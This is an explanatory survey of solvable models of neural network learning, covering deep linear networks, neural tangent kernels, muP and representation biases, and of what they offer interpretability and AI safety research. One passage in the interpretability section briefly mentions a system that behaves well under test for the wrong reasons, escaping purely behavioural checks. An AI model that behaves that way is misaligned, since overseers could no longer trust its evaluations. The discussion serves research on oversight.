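# Solvable models of representation learning and their use for interpretability and AI safety

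## What a solvable model is and what it would have to deliver

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Their developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns, and nobody can simply read what it learned off the weights. A solvable model is a much simpler learning system, for which researchers can derive mathematically how training proceeds, or where it ends, from the data and settings alone. Researchers hope that what holds in such models also holds in large networks, and that it will help them work out what happens inside a trained network (interpretability) and keep AI systems from doing harm (safety).

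### A network small enough to check by hand

We can introduce the vocabulary with a small dataset from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). The network has to predict the properties of four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. To simplify the arithmetic, we add a sixth property to the paper's five: both plants have roots.

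The input x is a list of four numbers, with a 1 in the position of the item being shown and zeros elsewhere. The output ŷ is a list of six numbers, one per property. A hidden layer of three units sits between them. A matrix of weights, W₁, turns the input into three hidden activations, h = W₁x, and a second matrix, W₂, turns those into the prediction, ŷ = W₂h. The whole network therefore computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, and the vector h is its internal representation of the item.

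Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth, summed over all items and properties. If every weight starts near zero, every prediction is near zero too, and since the table holds eight true facts ("the canary flies" is one of them), the loss starts at about 8. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For the second matrix the step is ΔW₂ = λ(y − ŷ)hᵀ, where λ is a small number that sets the step size: each weight changes by the error at the output it feeds, times the activity of the hidden unit it comes from. The rule for W₁ is similar, with the error passed back through W₂. After many repetitions, training could come to rest at weights that give these representations:

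| Item | Properties | Hidden representation h |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | moves, flies | (1, 1, 1) |
| Salmon | moves, swims | (1, 1, −1) |
| Oak | has roots, has bark | (1, −1, 0) |
| Rose | has roots, has petals | (1, −1, 0) |

The output for "moves" is half the first number plus half the second, which comes to 1 for the animals and 0 for the plants. The output for "flies" is a quarter of the first number, plus a quarter of the second, plus half the third, which comes to 1 for the canary and 0 for everything else. Oak and rose share a representation, so the network's best prediction for both is ½ for bark and ½ for petals. Those four errors of ½, squared and added, give a loss of 1. No other set of weights gives a lower loss with three hidden units, though another training run might separate the oak from the rose and merge the canary with the salmon.

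The second number in h is positive for animals and negative for plants, so "animal or plant" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network encodes in its representation. "Feature" has no agreed formal definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to the internal structure itself, which it defines as a geometric structure among the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects it, whatever its exact mathematical form.

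Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the representation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The canary's (1, 1, 1) is such a sum. Word vectors behave similarly in some language models, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

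Directions need not coincide with single units, or neurons. If we replace the second and third hidden units with their sum and their difference, and adjust W₂ to compensate, every prediction stays the same. But the two new units take the values (2, 0) for the canary, (0, 2) for the salmon and (−1, −1) for both plants. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would report a canary detector and a salmon detector and would miss the distinction between animals and plants, which is still present in the sum of the two. Saxe and colleagues also showed that training a network of this type from small random weights determines the hidden representation only up to an arbitrary rotation, so training does not fix which directions line up with single units.

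### Solved exactly, solved in a limit, or merely small

The network above is a deep linear network, which has several weight matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear between them. When the steps are very small, gradient descent turns into a differential equation called gradient flow. Saxe and colleagues solved this equation for uncorrelated inputs and tiny starting weights, which gave them a formula for how strongly the network has learned each distinction at every moment of training. The formula is exact for this simplified system under those conditions. More recently, *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* solved a case closer to practice, an approximation to word2vec, which is a widely used method for turning words into vectors. The solution needs only the statistics of the text and the training settings. The paper shows by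 experiment that the approximation behaves like word2vec itself.

Other models can be solved only when some quantity goes to infinity. If the canary network has infinitely many hidden units instead of three, and a nonlinear step between its layers, its training becomes simpler to describe, much as a gas follows simple laws that its individual molecules do not. How it simplifies depends on how the limit is taken. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two versions. If the starting weights are scaled down by the square root of the width, the hidden representations hardly move during training, and the network fits its data through a vast number of negligible adjustments. If the last layer's weights are scaled down by the width itself, the representations do change to suit the data. Both limits are mathematically valid, but they describe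 different behaviour, and a forum post on the paper, *thoughts on learning mechanics*, points out that picking the relevant limit is an art in which one can be wrong.

Some toy models are studied mostly by training them and examining the results. The best known in interpretability is the one Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition, the storage of more features than a representation has dimensions. Its smallest version compresses five made-up features into two dimensions and is trained to recover them. Parts of the model can be analysed on paper, but the main findings came from experiments. A toy model helps because the experimenter chose its features and so knows the right answer, which nobody does for a language model. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results.

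### The precedent from physics, and why it may not carry over

This approach has worked well in physics. The harmonic oscillator, a weight on an ideal spring, also appears in the theory of light trapped in a cavity and in quantum field theory. The hydrogen atom, which has a single electron, gave physicists intuition for a much wider class of systems. Redish (2020), in *Using math in physics*, describes the habit as learning how the mathematics represents the world one factor at a time. Sometimes a model applies more widely than its makers expected. The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down, turned out to describe fluids as well, although, as *Emergence* (2025) notes, a fluid is not magnetic and its atoms are not arranged on a grid. Simon and colleagues think neural networks suit the method unusually well. The equations of training are known in full, and an experimenter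 can record every weight, activation and gradient, so a formula from a simple model is easy to check against a real network. They think large networks are hard to understand because the process is complex, not because any of it is hidden.

However, the simplification may remove what the model is meant to explain. A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could, however many layers it has. A network whose representations hardly change cannot explain how representations form. A toy model with hand-made features may leave out whatever is peculiar to the features of real text. Physics has theorems that explain why certain details do not matter, but *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* finds little reason to think that they apply to most complex systems. It also warns that a mechanism that produces a phenomenon on its own may fail to do so once it interacts with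 other effects. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023), following Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, distinguishes toy models that show how something could possibly happen, as Thomas Schelling's checkerboard city does for residential segregation, from those that can show how it actually happens because they belong to a well-tested theory. A model of a neural network is closer to its target than Schelling's checkerboard is, because it shares its learning rule with the real network, but it shows only a possibility until someone tests it on a large network.

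### What interpretability and safety want from a theory

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network by the features and computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network, which is to know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Much of the motive is safety, because testers who see only a model's outputs can miss a system that behaves well under test for the wrong reasons. Barez and colleagues include this among the failures that the usual behavioural safeguards do not reliably guard against.

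Researchers examining a network must first decide what to look for, and that choice affects what they find. In the canary network, searching through single neurons and searching through directions gave different answers about the same weights. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability researchers make, often implicitly: that features are directions, that features and computations sit in identifiable parts of the network, that each feature or computation is active on only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. With a theory of training, researchers could derive these assumptions from the data and the learning rule, or identify the conditions under which they fail. For now, they are working assumptions supported by a good deal of evidence, and Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of solid theoretical foundations as an open problem for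 methods that decompose networks.

The need to know when a method misleads is easier to document. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss two popular tools. Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Both give plausible-looking interpretations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so some of the structure they find must come from the data or from the reader's interpretation of the output. The paper also discusses neurons that respond to a single class of object. These looked like natural units of explanation until experiments found that they damage performance, and later work traced them to a leftover of early training. A useful theory would have predicted this before anyone built explanations on such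 neurons.

Forecasts of what training will produce would also be useful for safety. Developers can already predict a model's final loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget, and they plan training runs on that basis. Forecasting is far less advanced for most of the properties people worry about. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in official labour statistics. Biderman and colleagues report that using the same proportion in the training images does not work, and that no existing training method delivers the result. They rank three goals for a science of training: predicting a property, intervening while a run is heading the wrong way, and, hardest, designing a run that reliably produces the desired property. They also concede that a curve fitted to past runs can predict without explaining anything,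 so successful forecasting is necessary for understanding but does not prove it.

### Four questions to put to every model

These demands and the objection lead to four questions about a solvable model. Did the model predict something that no one had yet observed? Do its predictions hold in networks trained on natural data? Does a method in use depend on the model? Would researchers have found that method without the model?

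Biderman and colleagues use an example from Darwin to illustrate a prediction made before the observation. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and concluded that a moth with a tongue of matching length must exist. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. Most successes of simple models instead explain results that were already known. For example, Saxe and colleagues derived from their equations that a network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, but simulations of a nonlinear network had already shown this order. The derivation is a valuable explanation, but the researchers knew the answer in advance, and a model with enough free choices can usually be made to fit a known answer.

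Natural data means text, images or sounds that people collected, as opposed to numbers drawn from a formula or a table made for the purpose. The four living things and the random features in the toy model of superposition are not natural data. The word2vec result meets the standard at least in part, because its inputs are statistics of real text. How closely the prediction matches the result also matters. Saxe and colleagues compared a plot of developing representations in a nonlinear network with one from their formula and pointed to the resemblance. A correct numerical prediction is less likely to be luck than a resemblance between plots.

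A method rests on a model if the model gives the reason to expect the method to work. For example, engineers who tune the step size on a small network and reuse it on a large one rely on the mathematics of infinite width. An interpretability tool depends much less on a toy model that its designers merely cite in their introduction, and it could still work if that model were refuted.

Whether people would have found the method anyway is the hardest question to answer, because nobody can rerun history. It still needs asking because practice often comes before theory. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and the Wright brothers worked from wind-tunnel tables of lift and drag before a full theory of flight existed. A method's dates and origins give some evidence. For instance, the use of sparse autoencoders on language models owes much to the idea of superposition, but the technique builds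 directly on what Barez and colleagues describe as decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning. It was therefore available without the toy model, though someone still needed a reason to try it on a language model's activations.

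## Linear networks and the order in which features are learned, 2013 to 2019

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the formula for when a network like the one in the canary example learns each distinction. Simon and colleagues list deep linear networks first among their solvable settings, giving them the role that the harmonic oscillator has in physics.

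### From two weight matrices to one equation

The network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x. Two matrices summarise everything that training takes from the data. Σ_xx is the sum of xxᵀ over all examples and records how the inputs correlate with one another. Σ_yx is the sum of yxᵀ and records how the outputs go with the inputs. The gradient flow for the squared error is then

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_xx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_xx)W₁ᵀ

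where τ is one divided by the step size. The bracket is the part of the correlation that the network does not yet reproduce. Although the output is linear in x, the equations are not linear in the weights, because the change in each layer depends on the current weights of the other.

Saxe and colleagues needed two assumptions to solve them. One is that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equal in variance, so that Σ_xx is the identity matrix. The canary network meets this condition exactly, since each item has its own input unit. All the relevant information then sits in Σ_yx, which a standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits into a sum of modes:

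Σ_yx = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern over the inputs, v, with a pattern over the outputs, u, and σ measures how strongly the two are associated. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns. In the canary data, one mode pairs the distinction between animals and plants with the properties that differ between them.

The other assumption concerns the starting weights, which must be small and aligned with the modes. Each mode gets its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to the rest. The first layer carries v onto that direction with strength b, and the second carries the direction onto u with strength a. If we put this into the gradient flow, every term that mixes two modes is zero, and each mode keeps just two equations:

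τ da/dt = b(σ − ab)

τ db/dt = a(σ − ab)

These imply that a² − b² never changes. It starts near zero when the weights are tiny, so a and b stay practically equal. We can now follow their product s = ab, which is the strength with which the network has learned the mode. By the product rule, τ ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s), and since a² and b² both equal s,

τ ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a ceiling. Growth is slow at first, because the error signal for each layer has to pass through the other layer, whose weights are still tiny. It is fastest at half strength and stops at s = σ. Integrating the equation gives the time a mode needs to get from s₀ to s:

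t = (τ/2σ) ln[s(σ − s₀) / (s₀(σ − s))]

### Two modes, one after the other

Suppose τ = 1 and every mode starts at 0.001. The formula then gives t = ln(σ/0.001 − 1)/(2σ) as the time to reach half strength. A mode with σ = 3 reaches it at ln(2999)/6 = 1.33, and a mode with σ = 1 at ln(999)/2 = 3.45. In a network with a single weight matrix, by contrast, τ ds/dt = σ − s, and σ hardly affects the time to half strength.

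| Share of final strength | Two layers, σ = 3 | Two layers, σ = 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 2.35 | about 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.70 | 4.55 | 2.3 |

The strong mode is nearly complete before the weak one has reached a tenth of its strength. The loss therefore falls in steps. It starts near 10, drops to about 1 by t = 1.7, and is still about 0.8 at t = 2.35, when the weak mode begins to have a noticeable effect. Smaller starting weights make the steps sharper. If both modes start at one millionth, they reach half strength at t = 2.49 and t = 6.91, but each still takes as long as before to climb from 10% to 90%.

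Saxe and colleagues tested whether the formula holds without the special initialization by training networks on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a five-level tree. Linear networks that began from small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, with some delay because the modes competed. A network with tanh units, which flatten large activations, also followed the curves reasonably well. They warned that this agreement with a nonlinear network was "likely to be problem dependent".

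With L weight matrices of equal starting strength, the equation becomes τ ds/dt = L s^(2−2/L)(σ − s), which reduces to the one-layer case at L = 1 and the two-layer case at L = 2. As L grows, the factor s^(2−2/L) approaches s², so a weak mode stays small for longer and then rises more abruptly.

This analysis led to a training method. If small mode strengths cause the wait, a network whose strengths start near 1 should avoid it. Random orthogonal matrices provide such a start because they preserve the length of every vector. Saxe and colleagues tried this on deep linear networks that classified MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The number of training steps did not grow with depth when the initial weights were orthogonal, but it did with the usual random weights, because a product of many such matrices amplifies a few directions and nearly erases the rest. In nonlinear networks, they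 examined only how error signals pass through at the start of training. With orthogonal weights at the right overall scale, a good share of the signal survived 100 layers of tanh units. The method is based on the model, but layer-by-layer pretraining, an older technique, was just as fast in their linear tests.

### How children and networks acquire categories

For the canary data, the decomposition gives four modes. Two have σ = √3, or about 1.73. One of these reflects how common each property is overall, and the other separates animals from plants. The remaining two have σ = 1 and separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. With the same settings as before, the network has half learned the animal–plant distinction by t = 2.15 and the finer ones by t = 3.45. The squares of the four σ values add up to 8, which is the loss before training. A network with three hidden units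 can learn only three of these modes, and the missing fourth leaves a final loss of 1.

Saxe and colleagues showed in their 2019 journal paper on semantic development that this order is general. They generated each property by passing it down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of it changing on each branch. In such data, broad distinctions always have larger σ than fine ones, so a deep network learns the broad ones earlier. Developmental psychologists report the same sequence in children. A one-layer network trained on the same data learns all the distinctions at about the same time, so the sequence requires both depth and hierarchical data.

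The theory also accounts for mistaken beliefs that children sometimes hold without being taught them, such as that worms have bones. In the canary network, the two broad modes each raise the prediction "the salmon flies" by a quarter, because animals fly more often than plants do. The canary–salmon mode subtracts that half, but it is learned later, so the prediction rises to about 0.35 at t ≈ 2.8 before it falls back to zero. Because training lowers the total error as fast as possible, some individual errors grow for a while, which provably never happens in one-layer networks.

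A third result concerns which categories a network can learn. Suppose a category consists of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties, hidden among N_o items and N_f properties that are otherwise noise. Saxe and colleagues showed that whether the network learns the category depends on one number, C = SNR × K_oK_f/√(N_oN_f), where SNR measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. The network does not learn the category if C ≤ 1. This threshold is low enough that, with an SNR of 1, a network can find 40 items that share 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties.

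The theory's fit with psychology is less impressive where the evidence is mixed. People often name things at a middle level, "bird" before "animal" or "robin", whereas the evolutionary tree always favours the broadest category. Saxe and colleagues found other patterns of similarity that favour the middle level, in which the categories at that level are strongly unlike one another. The theory can therefore accommodate the preference for middle-level names, but researchers would have to measure real environments to show that they have the required pattern.

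One new quantitative consequence was that, in a network that solves its task with the smallest possible weights, the matrix of similarities between outputs equals the square of the matrix of similarities between hidden representations. If brains learn in a similarly economical way, categories should differ more in behaviour than in neural activity. The authors knew of some evidence for this but said that nobody had yet tested the exact relation.

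### Which parts carry over to nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks, at least small ones, also learn broad features before fine ones and show plateaus followed by sudden progress. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, reports that some training choices that work well in deep linear models also work well in strongly nonlinear ones. Theorists have kept using the linear solution as a component. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses linear modules to build a theory of networks with ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones. The same sigmoidal curves also appear in the theory of word embeddings.

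The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs, but the inputs in natural images and text are heavily correlated, and learning then depends on those correlations as well as on σ. A tanh network is close to linear while its weights are small, so the formula may describe its early training, but Saxe and colleagues did not expect it to stay accurate once the units leave that range. The most serious restriction is linearity. If each of four switches is on half the time, independently of the others, the rule "output 1 if an odd number of switches are on" gives an answer that correlates with none of them. Its σ is therefore zero, and a linear network never learns it. Nonlinear networks routinely learn such rules, but the mode equation gives no estimate of when.

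A plateau in the loss is also a less reliable guide to what a network has learned when the network is nonlinear. In a linear network, a mode that has not yet lowered the loss is still too weak to matter. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) examined networks trained on problems such as addition, multiplication and graph search, and found that they learned intermediate features of the algorithm while the loss was flat or falling slowly. Many of these features disappeared after the loss had dropped, perhaps because the networks switched to another representation, so a feature found during a plateau may be absent from the finished network.

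Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, exactly solved a linear network with one hidden layer for any width and any starting weights, not just small, aligned ones. Their solution requires all the inputs to lie along a single line. This leaves only one mode, so the model cannot test the order of learning, but it does show what the assumption of aligned starting weights leaves out.

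Xu and Ziyin's solution tracks the angle between the weights into and out of the hidden layer. The network can learn by alignment, as the two sets of weights turn towards each other, or by disalignment, as they turn apart, which can happen when the initial output is too large. It can also learn by rescaling, as the weights change in size. If the layers start out parallel, as Saxe and colleagues assumed, the angle never changes and the network can learn only by rescaling. Xu and Ziyin think rescaling probably has little to do with learning features. On that view, Saxe and colleagues' solution correctly predicts the timing of learning in its special case but omits the process by which the layers align.

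The squared speed of learning in their model is a sum of two terms. One grows with the correlation between input and output, and the other depends only on the inputs and the starting weights. When the second term dominates, training is lazy and the hidden representations barely change.

Xu and Ziyin also looked for these mechanisms in nonlinear networks. Two-layer networks with four kinds of nonlinear unit showed alignment and disalignment much as the formula predicts. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, neighbouring layers became more aligned during training, unless the starting weights were large. Their most realistic test used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on small photographs. Larger starting weights led to larger final weights and lower accuracy on new images, even though every network fitted its training data perfectly. They attribute this to disalignment, which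 is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred it from the size of the weights and did not report the angles in that network. They also suspect that no substantially more general model of this kind has an exact solution, because the equations have too few conserved quantities like a² − b².

### Equally well learned, unequally represented

Many methods for interpreting a network look for the directions in which its activations vary most. The linear theory suggests caution, because these directions need not be the ones the network has learned best. At the end of training, each layer carries a mode with strength √σ, so the mode's share of the hidden layer's variance is proportional to σ. In the worked example, the strong mode accounts for three times as much variance as the weak one, although the network has learned both perfectly. Arguably, the larger share is appropriate,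 since the strong mode also accounts for more of the output.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs to answer two independent yes-or-no questions. The easy question was whether a particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. Each answer had its own output, so the two features contributed equally to what the network did, and after training it answered both questions perfectly on new examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained about 5%.

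Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When the network learned the hard feature before it saw the easy task, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest has to do with the number of ways to compute a complicated feature. A network can build "exactly one of A and B" from "A or B" and "not both", or from "A without B" and "B without A". Its activations then vary with these intermediate steps, and searching only for the final feature misses that variance. Counting every pattern of the four relevant inputs, and also training the hard feature first, eliminated the gap.

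The linear theory explains why some features are learned first. But in a linear network trained from tiny weights, the final representation depends only on the data, so the order in which the network encountered the tasks would not affect it. The mode equation therefore does not predict the lasting effect of learning order that the experiments found in nonlinear networks.

The bias recurred, with variations, in other settings. Features present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, represented features more strongly if they had to output them earlier. Image networks without shortcut connections between layers favoured colour, the easiest feature. But ResNets, which have such connections, favoured shape in one task even though they learned colour first, and a common training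 algorithm, Adam, combined with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) produced a slight preference for the hard feature. It is therefore hard to predict from simplicity alone which features a given large network will favour. Lampinen and colleagues also point to work by Fel and colleagues on ResNets trained on a million-image collection, in which simple features tended to appear earlier but also mattered more to the network's decisions. In natural data, a feature's large share of the variance may therefore sometimes reflect its real importance.

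The effects on common tools were large. Principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variance, preserved the easy feature perfectly with two components, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. A plot of the top two components shows two neat clusters but no sign of the hard feature, even though the network computes both. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking which inputs each represents similarly. By this measure, two networks that both computed hard features were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy ones. Classifiers trained on the representations also relied on the easy feature when both features were good predictors.

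This matters for safety because a feature worth finding could be complex, rare or learned late in training, and each of these tends to make a feature account for less of the variance in a network's activations. Low-variance features can still control behaviour. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction of the hard feature, they flipped the network's answers to the hard question without changing its answers to the easy one, and this took a smaller push than the easy feature required. They expect sparse autoencoders to favour high-variance features too, because autoencoders are trained to reduce squared error, and reconstructing those features reduces it most. They argued this from the training objective and did not test it.

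Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much the representation in a two-layer linear network can change without changing what the network computes. They derived formulas for every set of weights that solves a task, and found that among most of these solutions the representation can vary almost without restriction. For a task about a hierarchy of items, they chose weights with which the network still gave the correct answers but its hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

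The freedom shrinks if the weights, or the hidden activations together with the output weights, are as small as the task allows, because the data then determine all the similarities between representations. Training from small weights leads close to such a solution, which is why the hierarchy is visible in the networks of Saxe and colleagues. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise guarantees that the representation reflects the task, but robustness to noise in the weights does. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks.

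## Infinitely wide networks, with and without feature learning, from 2018

Removing the nonlinear steps from a network makes its output linear in the input. Another simplification keeps the network nonlinear in the input but makes its output linear in the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this second kind of linearity arises as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Their theory describes the whole course of training for a nonlinear network of any depth, but the hidden representations never change in this limit.

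### A network that is linear in its weights

Let θ be the list of all the weights and θ₀ their random starting values. As long as the weights stay close to where they started, a first-order expansion describes the output well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much a small increase in each weight would change the output for input x. It depends on x in a complicated way but stays fixed during training, so the approximate network is a linear regression with these gradients as its inputs.

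When gradient descent corrects the prediction for one example, x′, it also shifts the prediction for every other input x, in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures similarity as the network treats it at the start of training: two inputs are similar if learning about one changes the answer for the other. For half the squared error and very small steps, the prediction for x changes at the rate

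df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Since K is constant, this equation has an exact solution, which Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, wrote out for every moment of training. If the output starts at zero, training ends at

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

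where K is now the table of similarities among the training examples, k(x) lists the similarities between x and each of them, and y lists their labels. Statisticians call this kernel regression.

Suppose there are two training examples with labels 1 and 0. Each has similarity 1 to itself and ½ to the other, and a new input has similarity 0.7 to the first and 0.5 to the second. The formula gives the two labels weights of 0.6 and 0.2, so the prediction is 0.6. With η = 1, the average of the two training errors shrinks as e^(−1.5t) and their difference as e^(−0.5t). At t = 2, about 5% of the average and 37% of the difference remain. Like a deep linear network, the kernel model learns some patterns faster than others, but every pattern starts to improve immediately, with no plateau. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slowest patterns.

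### Why the representation stays where it started

The expansion is accurate only if the weights barely move. To see why they barely move in a wide network, take one hidden layer with n units:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x)

The initial weights aⱼ and wⱼ are random numbers of order 1, and φ is the activation function. A sum of n random terms with mixed signs grows like √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at order 1. The same factor appears in the gradient with respect to every weight, so one training step moves each weight by about 1/√n, and each move changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. Gradient descent makes the contributions of all n units add in the same direction, so together they change the output by about 1.

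With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01 while the output changes by about 1. With infinitely many units, the output still changes but no individual activation does. The kernel is also no longer random, because it averages over all the units. Jacot and colleagues proved that it approaches a fixed function, determined by the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays constant during training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proved that a fully trained, sufficiently wide ReLU network makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK.

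Lee and colleagues checked the scaling by training ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers. The change in the kernel also fell at close to 1/n.

This behaviour, which *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) named lazy training, does not require a wide network. If we multiply a model's output by a large number α, the original output needs to change by only 1/α to change the scaled output by 1. Almost any model becomes lazy this way, provided its output starts near zero. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to match the outputs of one with three. With α = 30, the larger network's weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. With α = 0.1, they grew and gathered around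 the three directions that the smaller network used. This second kind of training is called rich.

Under lazy training, interpretability researchers have little to explain in the hidden layers, because any feature they find there was already present in the randomly initialized network.

### Real networks learn more from the same data

Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between finite networks and their linear approximations, including for a wide residual network, a practical image classifier. They knew of the objection that lazy networks might be too simple to resemble real ones. However, two methods that agree at one dataset size can still improve at different rates as the data grow.

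Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured those rates in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a convolutional network, its linear approximation and the infinite-width kernel to tell dogs from horses in small, realistic images made by a generative model. In each case, the error on new images fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples, where a larger exponent means faster improvement.

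| Model | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation of the finite network | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| The network itself | 0.307 | about 10 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. The gap between the network and the infinite-width kernel grows with more data. If the power laws held that far, cutting the error tenfold would take about 1,800 times as much data for the network and about 50,000 times as much for the kernel. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues made it narrower or wider, changed the learning rate within the usual range, or removed the randomness from gradient descent. They do not claim that the advantage holds for every dataset and architecture.

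They had scaled their networks so that infinite width would give exactly the NTK. A network that beats the kernel must therefore start getting worse at some width. They saw this happen when classifying digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even. Accuracy first improved with width, then declined towards the kernel's accuracy as the network widened to 4,096 channels. The theory describes networks whose width far exceeds the number of training examples, which is true of almost no practical networks.

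The NTK leaves out changes in the network's representation during training. When Vyas and colleagues recomputed the kernel during training, it kept improving for most of the run. They also took kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million images and used each one to fit the same 500 examples. The more images a network had been trained on, the better its kernel did. What the network learned was stored in the kernel, its measure of similarity between inputs, which the original theory holds constant. The mathematics of the NTK is correct and still explains why very wide networks can fit their training data, but it doesn't explain how a network comes to represent its inputs, which is what interpretability researchers wanted to know.

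### Dividing the output by the width

The repair is to divide the output by n instead of √n. The gradient of each weight then shrinks to about 1/n, so we multiply the step size by n to compensate. The rest of the argument goes as before:

| Quantity in a network with n hidden units | Output divided by √n | Output divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| Initial output | about 1 | about 1/√n |
| Gradient of one weight | about 1/√n | about 1/n |
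| Step size | 1 | n |
| Movement of one weight | about 1/√n | about 1 |
| Combined change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |

Each hidden unit now moves by roughly the same amount however wide the network is. But this limit is much harder to solve, because the gradients change along with the features.

Several groups had analysed this scaling for networks with one hidden layer, in work called mean-field theory. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to deep networks. They considered every rule that scales the weights, their starting values and the learning rate by powers of the width. Some rules make the activations or the output grow without bound, and others leave the output at its starting value. They proved that every remaining rule gives either feature learning or training with a fixed kernel, but not both.

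In this analysis, the output of a network set up in the usual way blows up as the width grows if the learning rate is constant. If the learning rate is small enough to prevent this, the network ends up in the lazy regime. This result concerns the infinite-width limit, so a network of ordinary width can still learn features under the usual settings. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parameterization, or muP, which lets every layer change as much as possible without a blow-up.

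They tested the feature-learning limit on word2vec and compared the word vectors for American cities and states. Cities and states separated in this limit, whereas the vectors were essentially random in the lazy limit. The feature-learning limit was also more accurate at word analogies than the kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its accuracy as they became wider.

These results bear on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, the belief that a practical network roughly approximates an infinite one that would perform better. In muP, wider networks do consistently better, as the hypothesis predicts. The decline that Vyas and colleagues observed in very wide networks seems to contradict it only because those networks were approaching the lazy limit, which is the wrong limit to compare with.

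### Tuning a small model to train a large one

muP has a practical use because training a large model requires many settings, such as the learning rate, that nobody can afford to find by trial and error at full size. Engineers can try them on a small model, but the best settings for a small model often fail on a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, argued that they fail because the usual set-up scales different layers incorrectly.

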